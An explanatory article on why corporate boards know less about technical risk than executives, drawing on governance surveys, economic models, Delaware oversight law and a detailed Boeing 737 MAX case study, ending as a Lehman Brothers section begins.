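# Information asymmetry between executives and boards overseeing technical risk

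## How boards learn about technical risk, and why they know less than executives

A board of directors has final legal authority over a company. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves strategy and large commitments, and supervises the executives. Most directors of large listed companies are independent, meaning they are not executives and have no material tie to the company. They work part-time, and most of what they know about the company comes from the executives they supervise. Economists use the term "information asymmetry" for the difference between what executives and directors know about the company.

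The gap between what executives and boards know matters a great deal for technical risk. This is the chance of serious harm from how a product, system or model works, when judging that chance takes specialist knowledge that most directors lack. Engineers or analysts several levels below the boardroom are the first to see a flaw in flight-control software, or in the formula a bank uses to measure its exposure to a client, but directors still answer for it. Boards at Boeing, Lehman Brothers, Credit Suisse, Silicon Valley Bank and OpenAI all faced a version of this problem, and lawmakers and companies have tried to give directors their own sources of information.

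### What reaches the boardroom

Most American boards have eight to 12 directors and three or four committees, according to Tonello's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025). The audit committee oversees the accounts and the controls behind them, and at many companies it also oversees risk in general; banks usually have a separate risk committee. Full boards seldom meet. S&P 500 boards averaged 7.1 meetings a year, down from 8.1 a decade earlier, with a median of six, according to the *2025 US Board Index* from Spencer Stuart, a firm that recruits directors. Audit committees averaged 8.1. Directors of private companies reported a similar frequency, roughly seven to nine meetings a year, in the Private Directors Association's *Private Company Governance in 2026*.

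The chair normally sets the agenda with the chief executive, and executives and their staff write the papers that directors read before meetings. Spencer Stuart found that the same person holds both roles at 39% of S&P 500 companies, while 42% have an independent chair. *How much should boards know?* (Brennan and Redmond, 2013) quotes Britain's governance code, which makes the chair responsible for ensuring that directors receive "accurate, timely and clear information" and requires management to provide it. So even under a demanding code, executives report to the board on their own work.

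Risk information can reach the board by other routes. A chief risk officer (CRO), whose team measures and challenges the risks that business units take, may present to the risk committee. Internal audit, the staff who check independently whether controls work, normally reports to the audit committee. External auditors and regulators write letters. A whistleblower channel lets staff report a concern outside their chain of command, often anonymously. Directors visit factories and read newspapers. How independent these routes are of the chief executive varies by company, and a CRO whose slides the chief executive edits before the meeting gives the board little independent information.

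### Time, knowledge and layers of management

If each of those seven meetings filled a working day, the full board would spend seven days a year together, and would have to cover the accounts, executive pay, acquisitions and succession as well as risk. Directors prepare at home and sit on committees, but many also serve on other boards. For *Board effectiveness* (2026), the accounting firm PwC and The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed more than 500 senior executives. The most common answer to what held their boards back, given by 47%, was that directors serve on too many other boards, and 35% thought their board was slow to react to emerging risks and opportunities. Executives are not neutral judges of their supervisors, but the meeting schedule causes delays whatever they think. If a board meets six times a year, a problem that surfaces the day after one meeting waits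 about two months for the next, unless somebody escalates it (passes it to a higher level, by rule or by judgement).

More hours would not give directors specialist knowledge. Among the independent directors who joined S&P 500 boards in the latest year, 37% were current or former chief executives and 27% came from finance, according to Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026). About 17% had a background in technology or telecommunications, which the Society for Corporate Governance (2026) reports as tied with industry and manufacturing at the top of the list. That background is a loose proxy for technical competence, because it includes people who ran a telephone company's finances, and a software engineer has no special insight into battery chemistry. A lack of knowledge causes problems before any report reaches the board, because directors can ask for a summary of a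 test report they cannot read only if they know the test exists.

Several managers usually stand between the person who finds a fault and the board, and each selects and condenses what to pass on. They have to, because a company with tens of thousands of employees produces far more warnings than ten part-time directors could read. But this also causes filtering, in which information is lost, softened or delayed on its way up, whether or not anyone intends it. Without anyone lying, an engineer's statement that nobody has yet shown a component to be safe under some condition might become "testing continues" in the department's monthly summary and "on schedule" in the board paper.

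Even when managers are fairly conscientious, modest losses at each layer can keep most warnings from reaching the board. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning must pass through five layers, and each passes it on with probability 0.8. It reaches the board with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If the company adds a separate channel, such as a hotline to the audit committee, that works only three times in ten, the warning is lost only when both routes fail. That happens with probability 0.67 × 0.7, or about 0.47, so the chance that the warning arrives rises to about 0.53.

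| Arrangement | Chance that the warning arrives |
|---|---|
| Five layers, each at 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Five layers, each at 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Three layers, each at 0.8 | 0.51 |
| Five layers at 0.8, plus a channel at 0.3 that fails independently | 0.53 |
| Five layers at 0.8, plus a channel at 0.3 that works only when the layers do | 0.33 |

A poor second channel helps about as much as removing two layers of management, but only if the two routes fail independently. Multiplying 0.67 by 0.7 assumes that whatever stopped the warning in the chain doesn't affect the hotline. If staff keep quiet in both places because they fear the same executive, or if the hotline's reports go to that executive, the extra route can add nothing, as in the last row. Failures within the chain can also share a cause. Managers who have learned that the level above dislikes bad news will all hold it back, and an engineer who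 sends the warning three times gains little if the same person stops it each time for the same reason.

### Why a chief executive may tell an independent board less

Executives also have reasons to withhold information. Disclosing a technical problem can delay a launch, lose an executive a bonus or a job, and invite the board to interfere. In the PwC survey, 32% of executives agreed that management could be more transparent with the board about key risks or internal challenges, more than chose any other improvement for management. This admission is more credible because it reflects poorly on them, but the figure doesn't measure how much they withhold.

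The best-known formal account of this incentive is by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira. *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, a 2005 working paper published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007, starts from the fact that a board both advises and monitors the chief executive. The chief executive welcomes the advice but not the monitoring, and the board does both better when it knows more. The model has four steps.

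1. Shareholders choose a board with some degree of independence, I, between 0 and 1. A more independent board finds it less costly to overrule the chief executive.
2. The company faces a choice of project. The chief executive learns which set of projects is worth examining and decides whether to tell the board. With some probability the board finds out anyway.
3. A board that knows where to look investigates and learns which project would be best for shareholders. A board that does not know where to look learns nothing useful. Either board then decides how hard to monitor.
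4. If monitoring succeeds, the board imposes its choice. If it fails, the chief executive chooses, with the benefit of whatever advice the board has given.

The chief executive's preferred project differs from the shareholders' by an amount g, and keeping control of the decision is worth b to the chief executive. Because the board and the chief executive want different things, the board gives imprecise advice, revealing only the range in which the best project lies, and the chief executive allows for this. V₁ is the uncertainty that remains after such advice, and V₀, which is 1/12 in the model, is the uncertainty with no useful advice. These terms can be used to calculate the loss from disclosure.

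An informed board monitors with intensity I × (V₁ + g²), an uninformed one with intensity I × g². Telling the board therefore raises the chance of losing control by I × V₁. Against this the chief executive sets the gain from better advice, V₀ − V₁, and a smaller consolation: if the board is going to take over, it had better know what it is doing. The chief executive discloses when

V₀ − V₁ + I × V₁ × (V₁ − b) ≥ 0.

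If b is larger than V₁, the last term is negative and grows with independence. There is then a threshold,

I′ = (V₀ − V₁) / (V₁ × (b − V₁)),

and the chief executive tells everything to a board whose independence is at or below I′ and nothing to a board above it. When the formula gives a number above 1, even a fully independent board hears the truth. To put invented figures in, let g be 0.08, which makes V₁ about 0.026, and let b be 3. The threshold is then about 0.73. Double the value of control to 6 and it falls to about 0.36. The units are arbitrary, but the direction is not: the more executives prize control, the less independence a board can have before they stop talking to it.

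Shareholders who understand this choose a fully independent board when the threshold does not bind, and that board is well informed. When the threshold does bind, they can either choose a friendlier board, giving up some monitoring in exchange for candour, or keep full independence and accept the chief executive's silence. Adams and Ferreira show that accepting silence is never the best choice once the chief executive is sufficiently likely to be the only one who knows, because the board then has no other source of information. They conclude that rules which raise independence can make shareholders worse off unless the board also gets better access to information. They also consider a German-style two-tier system, in which one board advises and another monitors. The chief executive then speaks freely to the advisers, who are assumed not to pass the information on. If the chief executive values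 control more than better-informed supervision, the monitors have only the information they find themselves.

The model concerns the choice of projects, and the problem is probably worse for hazards, because directors who know little about a technology can give little useful advice about it. The gain from disclosure, V₀ − V₁, is then close to zero, which lowers the threshold. However, the model omits punishment. A real board can dismiss a chief executive who hid a defect, and that threat should encourage candour. Adams and Ferreira exclude such penalties because directors spend so little time in the company that they may not know what information they should have received, which is a fair description where technical risk is concerned.

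Some evidence from directors fits the theory. Adams (2009), in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, sent a questionnaire to all 1,796 resident directors and chief executives of listed companies in Sweden in 2005 and received 628 replies. Directors who felt that the chief executive often sought their advice also felt better informed by management and more active in discussion. Those who saw themselves mainly as monitors felt they participated less. These are perceptions, and the causation could run the other way, since a chief executive may consult the directors who already know most. On average, respondents also agreed that management gave them sufficient information. This is somewhat reassuring, but directors are badly placed to judge whether their information is sufficient because they may not know what management left out.

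### Whether outside directors help

If a lack of information limits independent directors, they should be more effective at companies that outsiders can easily understand. Simply comparing boards cannot test this, because performance also affects who is on the board, as when a company in trouble brings in outsiders. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2007) avoids this problem by using a change in the law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors, and stock exchange rules then required independent majorities on boards. In 2000, 36% of the companies in the sample did not meet the audit committee rule. These companies had to change for reasons unrelated to their performance, and non-compliance predicted a rise of 11.3 percentage points in the share of outside directors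 by 2005.

To measure how hard it was for an outsider to learn about a company, they combined the number of stock market analysts following it, the size of the errors in those analysts' earnings forecasts, and how much the forecasts differed. They then estimated that the legally induced rise in outside directors had very little effect on performance on average. When they separated companies by how hard they were to learn about, they found large effects in opposite directions. The table gives their estimates for a ten-point rise in the outside share. Tobin's Q is, roughly, a company's market value relative to the book value of its assets.

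| Change from 2000 to 2005 | Information cheap | Information costly |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | +2.9 points | −3.9 points |
| Tobin's Q | +19.3% | −31.3% |
| Cumulative stock return | +88 points | −69 points |

These figures come from a July 2007 draft. The published version, *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010), also reports that performance improves with added outside directors when information is easy to get and worsens when it is hard to get.

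The direction of the effects deserves more confidence than their size. On a board of ten, ten points is one director, and it is hard to believe that swapping one director moves a five-year stock return by 88 points. When Duchin and colleagues dropped the legal change and simply compared companies, the effect on return on assets where information was easy to obtain shrank to about a sixth of its size. Their equation also leaves out any direct effect of how hard information is to obtain on the change in performance, so a general slump among hard-to-forecast companies in those years could be mistaken for an effect of their boards. Armstrong, Core and Guay (2013), in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, point out that transparent companies tend to have more independent directors, but that it is unclear which causes which. If new outside directors press a company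 to disclose more, they can change how hard information is to obtain.

The study is at best indirect evidence about technical risk, because the analysts it relies on forecast earnings. It would rate a large manufacturer with dozens of analysts as easy to understand, yet forty engineers there could know about a design flaw that neither the analysts nor the directors had seen. The result does support the more general claim in Adams and Ferreira that independence without information is not enough and may do harm.

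### The argument that the gap is useful

Niamh Brennan, Collette Kirwan and John Redmond argue in *Accountability Processes in Boardrooms* (2016) that outside directors are valuable because of this gap, an idea they call the "information asymmetry paradox". In their account, managers have tacit knowledge, which comes from direct experience and which they often cannot put into words, while boards have explicit knowledge, which is second-hand and processed and comes from papers and presentations. When a director without that direct experience asks why something is so, the manager has to make the tacit knowledge explicit, and in doing so accounts for it. In an article for the governance magazine Board Agenda, they write that directors who knew everything managers know would have no important questions left to ask.

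The argument that boards can ask better questions because they know less than executives has merit. Explaining a familiar process to an intelligent outsider often exposes a step that nobody had checked. The argument also rules out trying to make directors know as much as executives, which would take all their time and probably remove the distance that makes their questions useful. But the 2016 paper offers a conceptual model without testing it, so whether boards with a wider knowledge gap ask better questions remains open.

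Deliberate withholding is hard for a board to overcome by asking questions. Brennan, Kirwan and Redmond concede that governance sometimes fails because somebody withholds information from the board. Brennan had earlier gone further in *Boards that work* (2010), writing that even the best boards cannot operate properly if executives deliberately keep key information from them. A question draws out tacit knowledge only if the director knows of something to ask about and the manager answers honestly. Ignorance of detail can be productive, as the paradox describes, when a director knows that a new system failed a test but does not understand why. If the director has never heard of the test, curiosity will not reliably lead to it.

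Filtering information without bad intent leaves directors just as ignorant as deliberate withholding does. If an engineer's doubt has become "on schedule" three levels up, the director doesn't know there is anything to ask about. The argument that boards can know less than executives therefore holds only where warnings reach directors, even in rough form, and directors then probe them. Directors seem to want such warnings. In the *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey*, from the National Association of Corporate Directors in the United States, they asked for risk reports that bring out emerging trends, and the association found gaps between the way boards discuss risk and the information they need.

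### What Delaware law expects of directors

How much a board must do about the information gap depends partly on the law, which for many large American companies is that of Delaware, where they are incorporated. Two rules matter most, and they are in tension.

Directors' duty of oversight is known as the *Caremark* duty, after *In re Caremark International*, a 1996 Delaware Court of Chancery decision about a health care company that had paid some $250 million after investigations into illegal payments for patient referrals. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must make a good-faith attempt to ensure that the company has an adequate system for reporting information to them. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), holding that directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or consciously fail to monitor the system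 they have. They might do the latter by ignoring a red flag, which is a warning that reaches them and clearly signals illegality or serious harm to the company. In either case the plaintiff must show bad faith, not just carelessness or a bad outcome, and for two decades courts dismissed most such claims at an early stage.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that the duty had some force. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream company, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder sued the directors, and the Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, partly because the company had safety manuals and regulators inspected its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it, and no procedure that required management to report on it. The complaint also alleged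 that executives had received a series of worrying test results and inspection findings, and that the board's minutes contained no sign that anyone had passed them on. The court held that these allegations, if true, supported an inference of bad faith. Food safety was "mission critical" because the company sold only ice cream, and managers' compliance with regulations did not show that the board had overseen it. The ruling let the case proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true. It established that directors can be at fault for failing to set up a system that keeps them informed of such risks, and a Delaware judge relied on it in 2021 in a shareholder suit against Boeing's directors.

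The other rule, Section 141(e) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The protection also covers reliance on outside experts if the director reasonably believes the matter is within their competence and the company chose them with reasonable care. Without a rule like this, few people would agree to serve, since no part-time director could personally verify an engineering report. But a director who knows of facts that contradict a report is not protected when relying on it.

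Together, the rules place the risk of a false report largely on the company rather than its directors. A board that sets up a real reporting system and pays attention to it has probably done its legal duty, even if the reports are falsely reassuring and the result is disastrous. But a board fails in that duty if it has no system for its most important risk, even if its executives are entirely honest. Delaware law seldom holds directors liable when they have a committee, an agenda item and a quarterly paper on the risk, but accept a paper that contains very little information. The plaintiff must prove that the directors knew they were failing in their duty, and directors whom nobody warned can usually answer that they did not know.

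## Boeing, 2011 to 2019: no channel for airplane safety

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Two public pension funds with Boeing shares sued the company's directors for failing in their duty of oversight (the *Caremark* duty). The funds used their right as shareholders in a Delaware company to demand its records, and they saw much more of the board's correspondence than outsiders usually do. They obtained about 44,100 documents, including board minutes and the chief executive's emails to directors.

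Zurn (2021), a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, let the main claim against the directors proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The opinion describes in detail what the directors knew, but it mostly presents the shareholders' case. At that stage a judge must accept the plaintiffs' well-pleaded allegations as true. Zurn also inferred that if the documents contained nothing in the directors' favour on a point, nothing existed, so the opinion would leave out any phone calls that nobody recorded. The law firm Weil noted in *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) that the ruling therefore depended on what directors did "or at least did not document doing".

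Boeing said it was disappointed that the case would continue, according to Fox Business' *Boeing shareholders may pursue 737 MAX claims against board, court rules*. Three days after the ruling, the directors' lawyers asked Zurn to clarify that the ruling settled no disputed facts (Abrams and Shindel, 2021, *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*). The same lawyers represented Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive from 2015 to 2019, so their replies were also made on his behalf. The parties settled before trial for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. It was then the largest recovery in a Delaware oversight case. The directors denied all wrongdoing, and when Zurn approved the settlement in February 2022, the judge stressed that they had "not been held liable" (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2022, *Settlement Hearing and Ruling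 of the Court*).

### How one bad reading could push the nose down

In 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, the main rival to Boeing's 737. Boeing could design a new airplane, which might take a decade, or put larger engines on the existing 737 in about six years. It chose the larger engines. They had to sit in a different place on the wings, and this tended to tilt the nose too far up in flight. After aerodynamic fixes failed, Boeing's engineers turned to software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). In its final form it worked like this:

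1. A sensor on the outside of the airplane measures the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air.
2. If the reading is too high, MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the tail rises and the nose drops.
3. If the reading stays too high, MCAS can do the same again.

MCAS took its reading from a single sensor. If a bird or ice damaged that sensor, it could indicate a steep climb in level flight, and the software would push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. The original design partly guarded against this by activating MCAS only if the airplane was also pulling a high G-force. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and dropped that condition, so a high sensor reading alone could activate it.

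According to the complaint, Boeing engineers proposed in 2013 to add a feature from the 787 Dreamliner that could detect a false sensor reading, and managers refused because of the cost and the extra pilot training. In late 2015 an engineer asked in writing whether the airplane was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Boeing's safety analysis found that an MCAS failure could be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to recognise it and respond. The analysts assumed a response within four seconds, so they rated a hazardous outcome as almost inconceivable.

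The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, also had incomplete information. Boeing sent the agency a safety assessment of MCAS in 2014 but did not update the assessment after changing the software. The FAA then allowed pilots of the older 737 to qualify on the MAX with a tablet course, and the manuals for American airlines contained no substantive description of MCAS. In January 2021 Boeing consented to a criminal charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. That agreement supports the shareholders' account of how Boeing dealt with the FAA, but the charge did not concern what executives told the board.

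### What "safety" meant in the boardroom

The board approved the MAX in August 2011. Three people at the meeting said that no director asked how larger engines might affect safety. Directors asked about the choice of engine, the schedule, staffing, and what Boeing would owe customers if the airplane underperformed. They then gave James McNerney, then chief executive, authority to settle the final specifications and build the airplane without coming back to them. The directors can hardly be blamed for not asking about MCAS, which did not yet exist, but the delegation meant that nobody was required to tell them about it once it was developed.

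From 2011 until August 2019 the board had five standing committees: audit, finance, compensation, special programs, and one for governance, organization and nominations. None was responsible for airplane safety, and none of their charters mentioned it. The audit committee dealt with risk in general and every year reviewed a list of top risks that staff collected from all the business units. Directors could have learned of a design hazard from that list, but according to Zurn, it concentrated on production and finance, and the committee never discussed the safety of the MAX between its development and its grounding.

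The shareholders pointed out that six American airlines had board-level safety committees or controls. The comparison is a little unfair to Boeing, since airlines fly aircraft rather than design them. But John Briggs, a Boeing director who retired in 2011, had observed that the board had no tools for overseeing safety.

In board papers, the word "safety" usually referred to factory injuries. Directors heard workplace accident statistics as part of a programme called "Go for Zero" and received reports headed "Environment, Health & Safety". Muilenburg's monthly business summary to the board included a dashboard on competitors, but it had no safety figures until 13 March 2019, the day the FAA grounded the MAX. The figures he added then covered lost workdays, recordable injuries and near misses. A director skimming the agenda could easily have believed that the board was already covering safety.

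Boeing had an internal Safety Review Board for hazards in its airplanes, but it had no link to the board of directors. It operated below the most senior officers, and managers such as the chief pilot and the chief project engineer handled the concerns it received. No rule required these managers to report anything to the directors, and no committee of directors reviewed whistleblower complaints about product safety.

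Warnings from employees therefore stopped with managers. In the summer of 2018 a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, Washington, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that, for the first time, he hesitated to put his family on a Boeing airplane. When he said at a meeting that he had seen the military halt operations over much less, his superior replied that the military did not have to make a profit. The manager retired soon afterwards. In July 2018 the department that test-flies new airplanes wrote to executives that schedule pressure and a decline in pilots' experience were eroding safety margins. The company's employee relations director forwarded the letter to the chief engineer but filtered the warning by describing the letter as mainly a request for better pay and benefits.

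The complaint correctly describes these warnings as evidence of a missing channel, but they would not have exposed the flaw in MCAS because they concerned overworked staff and production pressure. The evidence about MCAS was in technical analyses and engineers' questions, which probably would not have reached a complaint hotline.

Boeing's lawyers answered that the board did oversee safety, because directors had visited the factories, heard updates on the MAX's development, and followed the FAA's long certification review. When asked at the hearing for a rule that required management to report safety problems, they described a practice in which management raised a safety issue when it thought the board should hear about it. They could not point to a written rule, and they conceded that nothing in the record suggested anyone had briefed the board on MCAS before the first crash. Zurn held that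 leaving that choice to management was not a reporting system.

The FAA's review relied on Boeing's own description of MCAS, which was out of date. The review was therefore not an independent check on what the company told the board, though most directors would be reassured by it. Both drew on the same company information, so they failed at the same time.

### From Lion Air to the grounding

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, minutes after leaving Jakarta, with 189 people aboard. MCAS had repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots searched a checklist that did not mention it. Boeing began to revise the software within days after the flight recorder was recovered.

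The earliest message to directors in the record is a half-page email that Muilenburg sent on 5 November, a week after the crash. He listed who was investigating, passed on an Indonesian official's statement about a damaged airspeed indicator, and said that management believed the MAX fleet was safe. He did not mention MCAS. The next day Boeing warned airlines that a false angle-of-attack reading could push the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time. On 7 November the FAA cited Boeing's analysis in an emergency directive and called this an unsafe condition requiring immediate action. Muilenburg wrote to the chief financial officer that the change to the flight manual must not become an obstacle to near-term deliveries.

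Abrams and Shindel replied that the crash happened over water in Indonesia, that Boeing depended on the authorities there for data, and that details about MCAS were still emerging or unknown. They added that discovery might reveal earlier contacts with directors. Their reply is a fair explanation for the week's delay but is less convincing about the contents of the email, because within a day Boeing knew enough to describe the failure to airlines.

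On 12 November, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about the new system, MCAS. The next day, Arthur Collins, an independent director, forwarded a news summary to Muilenburg and wrote that he was sure Muilenburg would brief the board. David Calhoun, the lead director, also advised him to write to the directors. In his memo, Muilenburg called the report "categorically false", defended the existing procedures and blamed the Lion Air crew. On 10 November, Boeing had begun to give airlines the information that the newspaper said they had lacked, by sending them a description of MCAS.

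Collins and Calhoun had prompted this memo, so Zurn's statement that the board requested none of Muilenburg's messages in these weeks seems slightly too strong. But Collins had asked for a briefing, not an answer to a particular question, and the opinion identifies no director who challenged the memo after reading it. Calhoun suggested limiting it to Lion Air. Kenneth Duberstein, Calhoun's predecessor as lead director, told Muilenburg that the press was terrible and that Boeing should respond more aggressively.

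Muilenburg invited directors to an "optional" telephone call on 23 November, the day after Thanksgiving. It was their first meeting of any kind about the crash, and nobody took minutes. According to its talking points, management planned to explain MCAS, acknowledge that false sensor data had contributed to the accident, and describe a software update that would limit the airplane's response to such data. It also planned to say that the flight manual referred to the function MCAS performed, that pilots already had the right procedure, and that the acting head of the FAA thought the airplane was safe.

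Both sides relied on this document. Abrams and Shindel cited it as proof that the board had held a special meeting on the crash and received a detailed briefing. The shareholders' lawyers argued that it was a draft and might not match what anyone said. If management followed it, the directors who joined the call knew by late November that one bad reading could set off MCAS and that Boeing was working on a fix. They did not know how urgent the fix was. In a risk assessment that Zurn says was done quickly but does not date, the FAA estimated that without a correction the existing MAX fleet would have a fatal MCAS crash every two to three years on average. Boeing's own assessment matched the FAA's. According to Zurn, management did not brief the board on that risk.

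Over the next three months directors had two regular board meetings and a few written updates.

| Date | What directors received or decided | What Boeing or the authorities knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 16–17 December 2018 | An agenda with five minutes for eight "watch items", including delays to MAX deliveries; five for a legal memo that covered Lion Air; ten for compliance risk | The alert for a faulty sensor did not work on at least 80% of MAX airplanes delivered. Boeing had known of the fault since August 2017 |
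| 16 January 2019 | One paragraph on the accident in the monthly summary, which said Boeing was "exploring" software changes | Boeing had started revising MCAS in November |
| 13 February | A monthly summary that did not mention the crash. It noted the software update and a record share price | The Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation by January |
| 24–25 February | A legal update, after which the board postponed any investigation of its own | Muilenburg and the general counsel learned in early 2019 of 2016 messages in which a Boeing pilot wrote of unknowingly lying to regulators. Boeing gave them to prosecutors in February and to the FAA in October |

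The December timings come from the agenda, so discussions may have run longer than planned. The legal memo's contents are unknown because Boeing redacted it before handing over the documents. Still, the agenda for the board's first scheduled meeting after the crash, which killed 189 people, set aside five minutes for the memo that included it. This suggests that directors were treating the accident as a legal matter.

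The reasons for the February decision are also unclear. Board minutes record only that directors would wait for the regulators to finish, or until they thought an internal investigation appropriate. According to the transcript of the settlement hearing in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the shareholders' lawyer said he did not know why Boeing had not investigated, because lawyers' advice to the board was confidential. A manufacturer has sensible reasons not to run a rival inquiry into a crash. But the board could have asked how MCAS came to depend on one sensor, and what Boeing had told the FAA about it, without getting in the way of investigators in Indonesia, because these were questions about Boeing's own files.

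Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people aboard. The next day Muilenburg wrote to directors about reassuring customers and regulators, and told colleagues that Boeing should make clear that no facts supported a role for MCAS. On 12 March, as other countries grounded the MAX, he told the board that those countries were responding to "public/political pressure, not by any new facts". Director Edward Liddy praised his leadership. On 13 March new data showed that the flight had followed the same pattern of dives and climbs as the Lion Air flight, and the FAA grounded the airplane.

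The two sides disagree about the board's part in that decision. The shareholders alleged that directors did not deliberate on a grounding until the FAA had acted, and that Calhoun misled journalists when he said otherwise. Abrams and Shindel answered that the board learned of MCAS's possible role on the evening of 12 March, met the next morning and recommended grounding. They said the interview transcripts showed that the complaint had misquoted Calhoun or that he was right. The case ended before anyone testified, so the order of events on 13 March is still disputed. On either account, two days passed after the second crash before management told directors that MCAS might have caused it.

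The FAA's conduct makes it harder to judge the directors. The agency had its own engineers and its own estimate of the risk, and it still let the MAX fly from November until 13 March. A well-informed board might have made the same choice. But Muilenburg later said that Boeing would have grounded the fleet immediately after the first accident if it had known then what it learned afterwards.

### Collins's proposal

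On 15 March, two days after the grounding, Collins wrote to Calhoun to propose spending almost an entire board meeting on quality. He wanted an update on the two crashes and on problems with two other Boeing aircraft, then a review of how the company built quality into its designs, factories and customer training. In a second message, he recalled that every board meeting at Medtronic, a medical device company where both men had been directors, had begun with product quality and safety, before financial results.

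Collins knew a better way to run a board meeting and had seen it work. But he told Calhoun that they should present the plan carefully, so that nobody would think the board had "lost confidence in management (which we haven't)" or believed there was a systemic problem. He left the decision to Calhoun and Muilenburg. Calhoun forwarded the messages to Muilenburg, who called them good input and said he had already added safety data to his monthly note. Muilenburg was also chairman of the board, so he helped decide whether the directors would look into his own inadequate reports.

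Zurn treated the messages as direct evidence that directors knew they should have had a system for receiving safety information. Abrams and Shindel objected that Collins had written of the board's "unwavering commitment" to safety and had denied any systemic problem. They warned that no director would dare to suggest improvements after an accident if a court might treat the suggestion as proof of bad faith. The objection has some force, because a person can recommend a better practice without having known that the old one was a breach of duty, and boards would learn less from accidents if directors kept such thoughts out of their emails.

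The messages show that after two crashes and a worldwide grounding, an experienced independent director still felt he had to apologise for asking about quality. If asking felt that awkward in March, raising the subject the previous November, when the chief executive was blaming the pilots and the press, would have seemed close to an accusation. A standing agenda item on safety avoids this difficulty because nobody has to explain why they are asking.

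The directors deferred to Muilenburg and supported him, but he told them little about MCAS. Adams and Ferreira's model predicts that a chief executive will be more candid with a friendly board. However, these directors could probably offer little advice on flight-control software, so he had less to gain from telling them.

### What executives withheld and what directors did not ask

Executives most clearly withheld information from the board after the Lion Air crash. By then senior executives had, or could easily get, the assessment that another crash was likely without a fix, and the opinion contains no sign that they passed it on. They also gave directors a one-sided account of the dispute over pilots' manuals. Muilenburg and the general counsel, Michael Luttig, knew early in 2019 about the pilot's 2016 messages. It is unknown whether Luttig mentioned them in his confidential legal updates.

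It is much harder to show that executives deliberately hid anything from the board before the Lion Air crash. The opinion does not establish that Muilenburg knew in 2016 that MCAS relied on one sensor, or that he had read the ten-second analysis. Much of the information directors lacked had stopped with engineers and middle managers, who had no instruction to send it higher, so a more honest chief executive alone would not have solved the problem.

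Directors also left a good deal unasked. As far as the documents show:

- The audit committee never requested a presentation on the safety of the MAX.
- The heads of engineering and of safety at the commercial airplane division, Boeing's largest business, had never presented to the board before April 2019.
- No director sought further written information about MCAS, the sensor, pilot training or the FAA's certification between the two crashes, although newspapers had raised most of these subjects by mid-November.
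- The first formal request for information about the causes of the crashes came on 6 May 2019, from a committee that the board had created the month before.

The two failures reinforced each other. Management could give a reassuring account because nobody had required anything more specific, and directors who accepted that account had less reason to ask for more. Ignorance is a weak excuse for the months after the Lion Air crash, because directors had read in the press about a system that pilots had never heard of. They needed no engineering knowledge to ask Boeing's chief engineer why it relied on a single sensor.

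The case against the directors is weaker for the years before the crash. The shareholders' lawyer, Joel Friedlander, acknowledged at the Delaware Court of Chancery hearing that it would have been very difficult to prove that directors' bad faith had allowed the defective airplane to reach the market. A regular safety report might not have kept the airplane off the market. If Boeing's analysts had reported on MCAS to a board committee in 2017, they would presumably have assumed that pilots respond within four seconds and told the directors that a disaster was almost inconceivable.

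## Lehman Brothers, 2007 to 2008: what executives left out of board reports

The board of Lehman Brothers, one of the largest American investment banks, received reports on risk at every meeting. It also had a finance and risk committee, which generally met twice a year under Henry Kaufman, a former managing director of the rival bank Salomon Brothers. Boeing's board had neither a committee nor a regular report for its most important risk. On 15 September 2008 Lehman filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in history. It had about $700 billion of assets and about $25 billion of capital, so a fall of less than 4% in the value of the assets would have wiped out the capital. Much of its funding came from loans that lenders could decline to renew the next day.

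The bankruptcy court appointed Anton Valukas as examiner to find out why Lehman had failed and whether anyone should be held responsible. For his *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, Valukas (2010) used board papers, internal emails, and interviews with directors and executives on both sides of the arguments. This evidence is broader than the shareholders' complaint against Boeing, but Valukas left the decision on any claim to the courts. He called a claim "colorable" when he found enough credible evidence for a court to uphold it.

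### Limits that executives raised or set aside

A risk limit is a cap a bank sets on its potential losses from one deal, one business or the whole firm. Lehman's main limit capped its "risk appetite", which Lehman Brothers' *SEC Risk Appetite, Risk Equity Review for CSE* (2005) defines as the revenue the firm was prepared to lose in a year. Staff calculated daily how much of the limit the bank was using. Executives told the board and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised Lehman, that the limit was a meaningful constraint.

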